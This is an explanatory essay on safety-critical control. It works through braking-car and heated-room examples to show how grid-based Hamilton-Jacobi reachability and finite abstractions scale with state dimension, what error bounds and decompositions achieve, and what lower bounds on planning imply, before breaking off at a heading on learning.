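# Why grids and model assumptions limit safety-critical control, and when model-free learning helps

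## What safety-critical control asks for

Safety-critical control is the branch of control engineering concerned with keeping a physical system out of states that count as failure. A car must not leave the road, a drone must not crash, and a powered prosthesis must not force its wearer's knee past its range of motion. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, call a system safety-critical when safety is a hard requirement that cannot be relaxed to gain speed or comfort. Control theorists have mostly started from equations for how the machine moves, while researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, have mostly started from data.

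### States that are already lost

The state of a system, written x, is a list of numbers that suffices to predict what the system will do next, and the state dimension n is the length of the list. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle on a straight road two numbers are enough, the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. The control input u is whatever the controller can set at each instant: here, the braking deceleration, anywhere from zero up to a greatest value a. The disturbance w covers everything else that affects the motion. Hsu and colleagues count wind and motor wear as disturbances, and also the errors of the model itself. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state:

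next x = f(x, u, w)

Over a time step Δt with no disturbance, the car's distance shrinks by vΔt − ½uΔt² and its speed by uΔt. A policy, or controller, is a function that maps each state to a control input. Most of the literature assumes the policy receives the exact state, although real sensors return noisy and incomplete readings.

The failure set is the set of states that count as failure, which for the car means d below zero. A car 20 m from the obstacle is outside that set. If it is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), though, it may have no way to stay outside. Under constant deceleration a, a car stops after v/a seconds and covers v²/(2a) metres while doing so, so it can avoid the obstacle only if

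d ≥ v²/(2a)

If the car can decelerate at no more than 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. At that speed and 20 m from the obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s even if the controller brakes as hard as it can. The states that satisfy the inequality make up the safe set, from which some controller can avoid failure from then on. In states outside both the safe set and the failure set, failure has not yet happened, but no controller can prevent it.

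Actions that break no rule now can still lead to a state from which nobody can prevent a catastrophe. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Air traffic poses the same problem. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), Bansal, Chen and colleagues consider two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, and compute the larger set of positions and headings from which they could lose that separation despite the best possible control.

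It is usually easy to find some set of states in which a system can stay safe. The car at rest in front of the obstacle, for example, is safe if it never moves again. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp because they could not certify any merge onto a moderately busy highway. The largest such set is therefore the useful one, and "safe set" refers to it from here on. Safety also differs from stability, the classical aim of control theory, which means that the state settles near a chosen target. A controller that always brings the car to rest one metre short of the obstacle is stable, but it is not safe if the car first overshoots that point by two metres.

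### The safety value function

For the braking car, school physics gives the safe set in one line. For most machines no such formula exists, and engineers compute the safe set through a function of the state. Let l(x) be the present safety margin, negative exactly when x is a failure; for the car, l is simply d. The safety value function V(x) is the smallest margin that the best controller will meet from x onwards. It satisfies a recursion:

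V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(next x) }

The worst margin still to come is either the margin now or the worst margin after the next step, given the best choice of u. The safe set is the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0, and the control input that attains the maximum is the best one for safety. (Some works reverse the sign: Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, let V measure the worst violation, so that a positive value means danger.)

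For the car, V = d − v²/(2a). At 25 m and 20 m/s, V is zero, and one application of the recursion confirms it. If the controller brakes fully for half a second, the car is at 16 m and 16 m/s, so V = 16 − 16 = 0. If it coasts for the same half second, the car is at 15 m and still at 20 m/s, so V is −10 and the car can no longer stop in time, even with 15 m of clear road. The maximum of V over all levels of braking, from none to full, is zero. The present margin is 25, so the smaller of the two is zero.

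In realistic cases nobody knows the formula for V in advance, so the computation runs backward in time. It starts with V = l, which includes no foresight, and applies the recursion repeatedly, adding one time step of foresight with each pass. For the car at 25 m and 20 m/s, with half-second steps, successive passes give 25, 16, 9, 4, 1 and 0, and then the value stops changing because the car has stopped. For the car at 20 m, they give 20, 11, 4, −1, −4 and −5. A controller that looked only one second ahead would compute a margin of 4 m and carry on, even though the car could already no longer stop in time. Hsu and colleagues report that the passes typically converge after finitely many steps. The continuous-time form of this backward computation is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

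The recursion takes a minimum where the usual one in reinforcement learning takes a sum. Ordinary value functions add up rewards over time, so a long stretch of good performance can make up for a brief failure. With a minimum, a single entry into the failure set determines the result, whatever happens afterwards.

### Three requirements under one word

So far the brakes have always delivered 8 m/s². Suppose now that one approach in a thousand is on a wet road, where full braking delivers only 5 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 40 m. If the controller detects the obstacle at 30 m and brakes fully from that speed, the car stops with 5 m to spare on a dry road but hits the obstacle at 10 m/s on a wet one. Engineers and researchers use at least three definitions of "safe", and whether this car counts as safe depends on which definition is used.

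Under robust safety, the system must stay out of the failure set for every disturbance in an allowed set W. The car fails, because W contains the wet road. To pass, the controller would have to detect the obstacle and brake at 40 m. The recursion changes by one term:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

Bansal and colleagues treat this as a game in which the disturbance is a second player that moves with knowledge of the control input. A wet road does not react to a driver, but the game is a suitable model because a guarantee has to cover the worst possible disturbance for whatever the controller does. This makes the controller cautious. If W also includes ice with 1 m/s² of braking, the required distance at 20 m/s increases from 40 m to 200 m, however rare ice may be.

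The second definition bounds the probability of failure by requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the state never enters the failure set. The car meets this definition when δ is one per cent. Applying it requires knowing how likely each possible disturbance is, and the usual formalism is the Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of control inputs, a probability P(x′ | x, u) for each next state x′, a reward for each step and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, point out that this formalism is equivalent to the control engineer's description, because f and the distribution of w together determine P.

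A probability bound is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers. Hsu and colleagues state the bound over the whole future, while Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, state it for each time step separately, which is a much weaker guarantee. The braking car, which crashes in one approach out of a thousand, has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one crash over a thousand independent approaches. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but doubtful for driving, where the most important events are often so rare that a statistical assessment misses them.

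The third definition limits expected cost. In a constrained Markov decision process, each violation carries a cost c, and the policy maximises expected reward subject to

E[ sum of c(x, u) over time ] ≤ budget

If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, the expected cost is just the probability of a crash, and the car passes again with a budget of 0.01. The two definitions can give different results when violations can repeat or differ in size. With an average budget of one violation per trip, a controller that commits one violation on every trip is as acceptable as one that commits ten violations on one trip out of ten and none on the rest. Brunke and colleagues place expected-cost limits in the lowest of their three levels of safety, where a method encourages the system to respect a constraint without ensuring that it does. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*,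 object that many real constraints must hold at every step, not just on average. Their examples include avoiding a collision and a robot arm holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass stands on a stable surface, with no second attempt. Much of reinforcement learning uses the expected-cost definition, so an experiment in which a policy stays within its budget does not show that the policy meets either of the stricter requirements.

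Zhao and colleagues also distinguish methods that satisfy the constraint only after training from methods that satisfy it throughout training. A learner that discovers the braking distance by crashing may end up with a flawless policy, but on a real road the crashes during training would still cause harm.

All of these requirements are relative to assumptions. A safety guarantee only states the conditions under which a system will avoid a given class of failure, as Hsu and colleagues reply to the complaint that such guarantees promise the impossible. They also observe that some dynamics f and disturbance set W will fit any recorded history, since one can always choose a model in which anything may happen next. Such a model is never wrong, but it can't be used to certify that a moving car will stop. The real assumption is therefore that W is narrow, for example that the brakes will always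 deliver at least 5 m/s² of deceleration.

### Methods with a model and methods without

A model-based method uses an explicit model of the dynamics to choose or check actions. A model-free method learns a policy or a value function from observed transitions without using such a model; a survey entitled *Reinforcement Learning* describes this as "Learn a controller without learning a model." *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides model-based methods into those that start from a known model and those that first fit one to data. According to Schoellig and colleagues, control engineers traditionally use physical models to prove that a system is stable and safe, while model-based reinforcement learning mostly uses learned models to reduce the number of trials needed. The boundary between model-based and model-free methods is somewhat blurred, and Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026)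 deliberately blur it further in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* to show what the two fields share. For safety, the practical test is whether the algorithm uses a representation of f.

For the car, a model-based engineer measures the braking deceleration a and computes the stopping distance v²/(2a), which defines the safe set. A model-free learner brakes at many distances and speeds, records each state, input, next state and margin, and uses these records to adjust its policy. If training succeeds, it learns to brake at 25 m from 20 m/s without the value a = 8 m/s² appearing in its program.

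The trials can take place on the physical system, but in practice they mostly happen in a simulator. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021), which trains policies on simulated flight, explains that the learner needs millions of trial-and-error steps, which would be too slow, costly or dangerous on a real aircraft, while parallel simulation compresses years of experience into hours or days. The learner uses the simulator as a black box that returns next states on request, and the algorithm never uses the simulator's equations. Somebody still had to write those equations, and the learner found 25 m because a programmer had entered 8 m/s² into the simulator.

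Errors in the simulator therefore pass into the policy. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) notes that most simulators let an action take effect at once, whereas mechanical parts respond with a delay. If the real brakes take 0.2 s to engage, the car travels 4 m first, and a policy that starts braking at 25 m, which was enough in simulation, hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. One remedy is to vary the simulator. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push objects in simulations with randomly altered dynamics, and the policy performed at a similar level on the real arm with no physical training. This is good evidence that a policy can tolerate a wrong model, but the designers still had to assume a range of dynamics, much as a control engineer chooses W.

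### Two separate costs

The safety recursion is difficult to apply for two reasons. It requires V at every state the system might enter next, and the standard way to store V is a grid over the whole state space. The grid's size, and with it the computation and memory required, grows exponentially with n; Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous state variables. The recursion also requires knowing f, to determine which state comes next, and a faster computer does not remove that requirement.

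Some methods need only one of the two, a grid or a model of the dynamics. Control barrier functions, which certify a safe region through a condition on the control input, need the dynamics but no grid. Classical reinforcement learning on a table of cells can learn without the dynamics, but its table grows as fast as any other grid. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, and *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) used it to approximate the safety value function. This approach needs neither the grid nor the equations, but if it trains in a simulator, it still depends on a model that someone built. Schoellig and colleagues also list it as having no built-in safety guarantees. The case for model-free learning on a given machine thus depends on whether the grid or the model is the obstacle, and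 on how much of a guarantee the operators can give up.

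## How grid methods work and how their cost grows

A grid method stores the safety value function V at finitely many states and interpolates between them, because a computer cannot store V at infinitely many. The two main grid methods are Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which assumes the worst allowed disturbance, and finite abstraction, which computes the probability of staying safe under random disturbances. Both require known dynamics f.

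### Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation on grid points

Over a short time step Δt the state moves by about Δt · f(x, u, w). V at the next state is therefore about V(x) + Δt · ∇V(x) · f(x, u, w), where the gradient ∇V(x) lists the slopes of V along each axis. With this approximation the safety recursion becomes an update that needs only V and its slopes at x:

new V(x) = min{ l(x), V(x) + Δt · r(x) }

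r(x) = max over u of min over w of ∇V(x) · f(x, u, w)

The function r(x), called the Hamiltonian, is the rate at which V changes along the motion under the best control and the worst disturbance. As Δt shrinks to zero, the update becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), solving this equation on a grid gives the closest available approximation to the largest safe set.

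For the braking car, the user first chooses a range of states, say distances from 0 to 100 m and speeds from 0 to 40 m/s, and places grid points 1 m and 1 m/s apart, 4,141 in all. The solver sets V = l = d at every point. On each pass, it estimates the slopes of V at each point from the values at neighbouring points. On the first pass, the slope is 1 along the distance axis and 0 along the speed axis. Distance falls at rate v and speed falls at rate u, so r = −v regardless of braking. This pass gives V = d − vΔt, which decreases with speed, so on the second pass full braking gives the best rate, r = −v + 8Δt. After enough passes to cover T seconds, V is close to d − vT + 4T². When the car has stopped, at T = v/8, this expression equals the exact answer, d − v²/16.

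The time step has to be small for two reasons. First, each pass treats the motion as a straight line. At 25 m and 20 m/s, where V should be 0, half-second steps give −5 m and hundredth-second steps give −0.1 m. Second, the calculation becomes unstable if the state can cross more than about one cell per step. *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022), a software library for such problems, divides the greatest rate of change along each axis by the spacing, adds the results, and sets Δt to one divided by that sum. For the car this is 1/(40 + 8), or about 0.02 s. Stopping from 40 m/s takes 5 s, so the calculation needs 240 passes. Halving the spacing doubles both the number of passes and the number of points along each axis, so the total work grows roughly as M^(n+1), where M is the number of points per axis.

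V usually has kinks, so real solvers add a little artificial smoothing to keep the kinks from causing oscillations. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, estimate each slope from a six-cell neighbourhood along its axis and extrapolate at the edge of the box, where neighbours are missing.

### Points, memory and hours

With M points per axis the grid has M^n points. For M = 101, which divides each axis into a hundred steps, and 8 bytes per stored value, the totals are:

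| State dimension n | Grid points | Memory for one copy of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 | 82 kB |
| 3 | 1.03 million | 8.2 MB |
| 4 | 104 million | 0.83 GB |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 84 GB |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 8.5 TB |
| 8 | 1.08 × 10¹⁶ | 87,000 TB |

Each additional state variable multiplies the memory required by 101, so a computer with a hundred times the memory can handle about one more variable. Models with eight state variables are not unusual. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) describe a racing car with eight: progress along the track, sideways error, heading error, speed, turn rate, sideslip, steering angle and torque. They approximate V for this car with a neural network instead of a grid.

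The other way to save memory is to use fewer points per axis. A 32 GB memory can hold one copy of V in six dimensions if M is at most 39, and in eight dimensions if M is at most 15. Bui and colleagues ran their six-dimensional example with 25 points per axis. The measured times for their library on a 16-thread desktop processor appear below, along with times for Weekly and Bayen's solver, which was written for a workstation graphics card.

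| Solver | Grid | Points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues | 100³ | 1.0 million | 0.56 s |
| | 60⁴ | 13 million | 19 s |
| | 40⁵ | 102 million | 7 s |
| | 25⁶ | 244 million | 24 hours |
| Weekly and Bayen | 51³ | 0.13 million | 0.009 s |
| | 101³ | 1.0 million | 0.10 s |
| | 31⁴ | 0.92 million | 0.016 s |
| | 51⁴ | 6.8 million | 0.22 s |

The computation times that Bui and colleagues report do not rise smoothly with dimension, because they used a different physical system for each number of dimensions. Their six-dimensional case, an underwater vehicle in waves, had only 2.4 times as many points as the five-dimensional one but took about 12,000 times as long. They also give two times for the five-dimensional case, 7 s in one comparison and 0.72 s in another. On a personal computer with 32 GB of memory, an older MATLAB toolbox could not complete the six-dimensional case. Hsu and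 colleagues also give six dimensions as the limit. The toolbox stores a full array for each temporary quantity, such as the slope along each axis, and the number of these arrays grows with n. The newer library computes each point's new value directly, without these arrays.

Weekly and Bayen solved the same four-dimensional pursuit problem at two resolutions, which allows a fairer check of the M^(n+1) rule. Going from 31 to 51 points per axis multiplied the number of points by 7.3 and the time by 13.5. The rule predicts that the time would grow by a factor of 12.

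Engineers have usually computed V once, over minutes or hours, and stored it. If the road then turns wet and full braking drops from 8 to 5 m/s², the stored table overstates the safe set. Weekly and Bayen's solver recomputes a three-dimensional problem with 51 points per axis 112 times a second, or 35 times a second on a small computer meant for robots, so it could update the table when braking changes. In four dimensions, one computation with 51 points per axis takes nearly seven times the length of a 30 Hz control cycle. Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants," meaning that their solver is faster but its computation time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

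### Finite abstractions

A finite abstraction replaces the continuous system with a Markov decision process that has finitely many states. Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example, a heated room whose temperature must stay between 19 and 21 °C for ten time steps. The heater has ten settings u between 0.03 and 0.57. The next temperature is

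next x = (0.978 − 0.05u)x + 2.5u − 0.022 + noise

where the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.316 °C.

The engineer cuts the interval into n_x cells and picks one representative point in each, such as its centre. The engineer then computes the probability of moving from each representative point to each cell under each heater setting, by integrating the transition density over the destination cell. For instance, with cells 0.2 °C wide, a room at 20.1 °C with the heater at 0.33 has a probability of about 0.25 of being between 20.0 and 20.2 °C one step later. These probabilities form the transition matrix P.

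Dynamic programming does the rest. Let p_k(i) be the best probability of staying in range for k more steps from cell i. It equals 1 for k = 0, and

p_k(i) = max over u of the sum over cells j of P(j | i, u) · p_(k−1)(j)

The sum covers only cells inside the allowed range, so it excludes the probability of leaving that range. After ten passes, the table holds the highest probability of staying in range from each starting cell and the best heater setting for each cell and time. The controller then looks up the setting for the cell that contains the measured temperature. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems use similar tables.

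With n_u inputs, the transition matrix has n_x · n_u rows and n_x columns. For the room at a cell width of 0.01 °C, this means 2,000 rows and 200 columns, which a computer can handle easily. But the matrix grows with the square of the number of cells, which rises quickly with dimension. With 101 cells per axis and ten inputs, the matrix for a system with only three state variables has about 10¹³ entries. That is ten times the number of points in a six-dimensional value function, and storing them would take 85 TB. Each entry also requires an integral over an n-dimensional cell, and Lavaei and colleagues count these integrals as one of the two bottlenecks of the approach. The other is the dynamic programming over n_x · n_u values. This bottleneck remains even if a program uses Q-learning to learn those values on the same cells without forming the matrix.

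Some of this computation and storage can be avoided. When the noise is small, most entries are practically zero and a program need not store them. When the noise acts independently on each axis, the n-dimensional integral is a product of n one-dimensional integrals. If the integrals are intractable, simulation can replace them. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) estimates the entries by running the controlled system repeatedly from each cell. However, estimating a probability of 0.01 to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10,000 runs.

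### Why the cells cannot be large

Coarser cells would make every number above smaller, but a controller that receives only the current cell, not the exact state, must be safe for every state in that cell. For the braking car, suppose a cell is centred on 20 m/s and is 1 m long and 1 m/s wide. Its worst corner is 0.5 m closer to the obstacle and 0.5 m/s faster than its centre, so guaranteeing safety for the whole cell requires about 1.8 m of extra distance at the centre. With cells of 5 m by 5 m/s, the extra distance is about 9 m, on top of a stopping distance of 25 m. The paper on reach-avoid probabilities also uses a margin at the centre large enough to cover the rest of the cell. This margin removes more of the true safe set as the grid gets coarser.

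The known error bounds for Hamilton-Jacobi methods are demanding. Golpashin, Clark and Conway (2026), in *Adaptive Grid Refinement for Optimal Feedback Control*, restate one for a closely related problem, in which the controller minimises a discounted cost. From here on let δ be the diameter of the largest cell. The error in V is at most

C · √Δt + C′ · δ/Δt

for constants C and C′, provided that the discount rate exceeds the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. To halve this bound one must divide Δt by four and δ by eight. In two dimensions that multiplies the number of points by 64, and in six by 262,144. If the value function is smooth, δ²/Δt takes the place of δ/Δt and the factor in six dimensions drops to 512. Safety value functions are seldom smooth, however. Weekly and Bayen note that taking the minimum at each step creates a front where the slope jumps, and there their fifth-order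 scheme loses its formal accuracy.

Measured errors are much smaller than this in low dimensions. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) compares a set computed on a two-dimensional grid with the same set extracted from a three-dimensional one. With 300 points on each of the two shared axes, the boundaries differed by at most 0.0017 in normalised units, less than the grid spacing. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with an established one on a three-dimensional pursuit problem with 51 points per axis, and the two unsafe sets differed by four cells in about 11,200.

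Two programs computed an unsafe set on a four-dimensional grid with 31 to 51 points per axis, and one program's set was more than 7 per cent smaller than the other's. Refining the grid did not close the gap. Most of it arose because the unsafe set touched the edge of the box covered by the grid, where the programs extrapolated differently. The rest came from different amounts of smoothing. Matching the extrapolation and smoothing reduced the gap to 0.6 per cent or less. The box therefore has to contain the unsafe set with a margin, which requires more points on every axis to keep the same spacing.

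For finite abstractions, Lavaei and colleagues use an explicit bound that Soudjani and Abate proved in 2013. Fix a policy that applies the same input throughout each cell, and let p_k(x) be the true probability of staying in the specification set A (for the room, the interval from 19 to 21 °C) for k more steps. Then

p_k(x) = ∫ over A of t(x′ | x) · p_(k−1)(x′) dx′

where t(x′ | x) is the transition density, which describes how likely each next state x′ is from x. Suppose the density has Lipschitz constant H, so that moving the present state by a distance s changes the density at any x′ by at most H·s. Two states in one cell are at most δ apart, and p_(k−1) is never more than 1. Their values of p_k therefore differ by at most δ · H · L, where L is the measure of A, meaning its length, area or volume.

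Replacing every state in a cell by its representative point thus adds an error of at most δHL per step. Errors from earlier passes carry over, but only as averages with weights that sum to at most one, so they do not grow. After T steps the total is at most

ε = T · δ · H · L

The best probabilities for the grid and the real system can differ by up to 2ε, because each has its own best policy.

How large H is depends on the noise. *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) gives the steepest slope of a normal density as 1/(σ²√(2πe)), where σ is the standard deviation. For the room this is 2.42, and multiplying by 0.978, the fraction of the present temperature that carries over, gives H = 2.37. With L = 2 and T = 10, cells of 0.01 °C then give ε = 0.47. Lavaei and colleagues obtain a tighter figure, 0.2468. Their number matches H = 2.468 and L =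 1, evidently because their formula for H has already integrated over the next temperature and the length of the interval should not enter twice. Their results for the room are:

| Cell width δ (°C) | Cells | Bound ε | Best probability computed on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 4.94 | 0.9743 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 1.23 | 0.9753 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.49 | 0.9753 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.247 | 0.9753 |

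A bound above 1 is useless for a probability, so the grids of 10 and 40 cells guarantee nothing. With 200 cells, the engineer can guarantee only that the computed policy keeps the room in range with probability at least 0.73. Reducing ε to 0.01 would require cells about 0.0004 °C wide, or about 4,900 cells on a two-degree interval.

Yet ten cells give the same computed probability as 200 to within 0.001, so the actual error at δ = 0.2 is probably thousands of times smaller than the bound. The bound assumes that the density changes as fast as possible everywhere, and always in the harmful direction. Ten cells are enough for an engineer who wants a good thermostat, but someone who must certify the system cannot rely on agreement between grids, because a narrow region of danger could fall between the points of all of them.

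The bound also becomes looser as the noise decreases. In the formula that Lavaei and colleagues use for H, halving the noise doubles the number of cells needed, and with no noise the bound is infinite, although a system without noise is easier to predict. Their second example is a stretch of road whose traffic density must stay below 20 vehicles. It has a standard deviation of 1.95 vehicles, and only 39 per cent of the present density carries over to the next step. In this example, δ = 0.01 gives ε = 0.016, which is a useful guarantee.

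Adding a dimension to the room example greatly increases the number of cells. With two unconnected rooms of the same kind, the formula gives twice the H, and the diagonal of a square cell is longer than its side, so ε = 0.01 requires about 14,000 cells along each axis, or 195 million in total. In *FAUST²* (2014), a tool for building abstractions, the user enters the horizon and the largest acceptable error, and the program derives the grid from the Lipschitz constant and displays an estimated running time before it starts.

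### What structure can save

Theorists have proved that, in the worst case, the computation any algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so any large reduction has to exploit some particular feature of the system. The simplest way is to use fewer grid points for some variables than for others. For a five-variable car on a race track, Wang and colleagues use a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, with the two smallest counts for speed and turn rate. That makes about 160 million points, 66 times fewer than a grid with 101 points on every axis.

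Adaptive grids carry this further by placing points where the interpolation error is largest. In the braking car, V = d − v²/16 is a straight line along the distance axis and gently curved along the speed axis. Two points along distance and nine along speed, 18 in total, would represent it to within 0.4 m, whereas the uniform grid had 4,141 points. V isn't known beforehand, so the program has to find where it is simple. Golpashin and colleagues train a reinforcement-learning agent to add or remove points based on three local measurements: how dense the points are, how badly the current solution violates the equation, and how near the edge of the box is. Abstractions can likewise use large cells where the transition density changes slowly, and the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) recommends such grids to remedy the shortcomings of the uniform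 bound. However, an adaptive grid saves little if V varies strongly along every axis.

Sparse grids leave out most of the points that need fine resolution along many axes at once, so the number of points grows roughly as M(log₂M)^(n−1) instead of M^n. For M = 128 in six dimensions, that means about two million points instead of four trillion. Sparse grids stay accurate only if V is smooth in a strong sense, with bounded mixed derivatives. Golpashin and colleagues cite work by Kang and Wilcox that solved problems with up to six dimensions more efficiently than full grids could. They add that sparse grids do worse as the dimension rises further and can miss steep or very local features. This is a serious weakness for safety, because kinks in V often lie where the best action switches from one manoeuvre to another.

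The largest savings come from decomposition, which splits the system into smaller ones. Suppose the state has two parts, y and z. Neither part affects the other's motion, each has its own control input, and the system fails if either part fails. Then

V(y, z) = min{ V₁(y), V₂(z) }

exactly, and a six-dimensional problem becomes two three-dimensional ones. With 101 points per axis that is 2.1 million points instead of a trillion.

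If the parts share an input, the formula overstates safety, because V₁ and V₂ are each computed as if the whole input were available. Braking and steering, for example, draw on the same tyre grip. In the tyre model of Dallas and colleagues, a car that uses 80 per cent of its grip for braking has only about 60 per cent left for turning. It may be able to stop in time or hold the bend, but not both at once. The error is on the safe side when failure requires both parts to fail at the same time. Two aircraft, for example, collide only if they are close horizontally and vertically at the same moment. The larger of V₁ and V₂ is then a cautious estimate, since it ignores manoeuvres that rely first on height and later on horizontal distance. Wang and colleagues describe decomposition as a way to reach higher dimensions that requires extra design effort.

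Weekly and Bayen exploit a more special structure in a simulation of six quadcopters that fight wildfires in shifting wind. With two coordinates per drone, the fleet has twelve state variables, but the drones are identical and do not interact in the model. The task is only to find which drone can reach each place first, and the solution for the whole fleet satisfies the same equation as the solution for one drone. A single solution on a 200 × 200 grid, computed in about 4 ms, therefore covers all six. In a separate test against six individual solutions, the combined solution assigned the same drone in 99.5 per cent of cells. The shortcut would no longer work if the drones had to keep apart, because that rule would couple their coordinates.

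Compositional abstraction extends splitting to systems whose parts interact. The engineer builds a small abstraction for each part and then bounds the error of the whole. For example, suppose the abstractions of two adjoining rooms each have error c in isolation, and an error in one room adds at most g times its size to the error in the other. Then the larger of the two errors, e, satisfies e ≤ c + g·e, so e ≤ c/(1 − g) as long as g is below 1. The bound is 2c at g = 0.5 and 20c at g = 0.95, and there is no bound once g reaches 1. More generally, a small-gain condition requires errors to shrink as they pass around every loop of interacting parts. Lavaei and colleagues cite abstractions built on such conditions, and others built on dissipativity, which requires a similar balance for an energy-like quantity that the parts exchange.

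Where the condition holds, ten rooms with 200 cells each need 2,000 cells in all instead of 10²³. It is more likely to hold in buildings and road networks, where each part acts mainly on its neighbours, than in a walking robot, whose joints all move one another. To show that g is below 1, the engineer needs a model of how strongly the parts act on each other.

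## Lower bounds on planning and on learning

A six-dimensional grid requires a lot of computation, but a better algorithm might not need a grid. To rule that out, a theorist must prove a lower bound, which is a result showing that every possible algorithm needs a lot of work on at least one problem.

Suppose a program must decide whether a state space contains an obstacle, and it can only query one state at a time to check for failure. If a state has n variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the space divides into 10^n cubes of side 0.1. If the program queries fewer than 10^n states, at least one cube contains no query, and an obstacle could fill that cube. The query results would be the same with or without the obstacle, so the program must be wrong in one of the two cases. In six dimensions, it needs at least a million queries, wherever it places them.

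### Planning with a known model

In *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989) proved a bound of this kind for planning, which means computing a value function from a model the algorithm can query. The state x lies in an n-dimensional unit cube and the control u in an m-dimensional one. Each step costs g(x, u), and the next state y has probability density P(y | x, u). The task is to compute J*(x), the least expected total cost from x under a discount factor α below 1, to within ε at every x.

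The functions g and P are Lipschitz continuous with a fixed constant. The algorithm consults them through an oracle, a subroutine that takes a triple (y, x, u) and returns the exact values of g(x, u) and P(y | x, u). It may choose each query in the light of all earlier answers. In the worst case, any algorithm needs at least

c / ((1 − α)² ε)^(2n+m)

queries, where c depends on neither ε nor α. The exponent is the number of coordinates in a query: n for the present state, n for the next state and m for the control.

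With six state variables and two controls, the exponent is 14, so halving the error multiplies the queries by 2¹⁴, or 16,384. With two state variables and one control, as for the braking car, the factor is 32. Raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the effective horizon from about 10 steps to about 100 and, with an exponent of 14, multiplies the bound by 10²⁸. For systems in which the effect of the starting state fades quickly, 1 − α replaces (1 − α)² and the factor is 10¹⁴.

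Uniform grids achieve these rates up to a constant factor, so the exponential complexity is inherent to this class of problems, and no algorithm can do much better than a grid. Requiring accuracy only on average over all states, rather than at every state, does not change the exponent.

The proof uses an adversary, an imagined opponent who alters the problem wherever the algorithm has not queried it. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988) give the simplest version in *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control*. The system has one state variable x between 0 and 1, a cost equal to x, and no choice of control. The next state y is uniformly random, so the transition density P equals 1 everywhere. Each query is a point (x, y) in the unit square.

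Suppose the square is divided into 10,000 cells of side 0.01, and the algorithm makes 2,500 queries, 25 in each column of 100 cells with the same x. Every query returns 1. The adversary then changes P in the other 75 cells of each column, adding a pyramid 0.005 high to each cell in the half with lower y and subtracting the same pyramid from each cell in the half with higher y. The pyramids' sides have slope 1, so P stays Lipschitz, and the probabilities in each column still add up to 1. On every step, the change moves about 0.06 per cent of the probability towards lower-cost states, by a distance of at least 0.37. With α = 0.99, the effect accumulates over the steps and lowers J* by about 0.02.

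The algorithm receives identical answers for the two systems and must produce the same output for both, so its error on one of them is about 0.01 or more. Halving that error requires cells half as wide and therefore four times as many queries. In general, the cells have 2n + m dimensions instead of two.

The theorem is limited in its application to safety because it concerns an expected sum of costs and requires a transition density. The heated room, whose controller maximises the probability of staying in range, comes close to this setting, but the braking car has no transition density because its next state is a single point. The theorem also covers only algorithms that learn about the model through the oracle. An engineer who has the car's equations can see that V is a straight line along the distance axis, and the theorem does not cover an algorithm that uses this fact.

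Many engineers also want a good controller more than an accurate value function. Chow and Tsitsiklis remarked in 1989 that their bound carries over directly to near-optimal policies. In *Errata “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”* (2007), they withdrew the argument but still thought the claim very probably true. Their one-dimensional example shows the difficulty because it has only one control. The only possible policy is therefore optimal in both versions of the system, even though 2,500 queries cannot establish its value.

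A weaker bound holds for policies. Rust (1996), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, points out that ordinary optimisation is a planning problem with a single state and no future steps. The number of evaluations needed to find a nearly best setting of m continuous controls can grow exponentially with m, because a narrow peak can lie between the settings tried. The gap left by the erratum therefore concerns the state variables. That gap does not help someone who must certify a controller, because a certificate requires the value itself.

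### Learning from observed transitions

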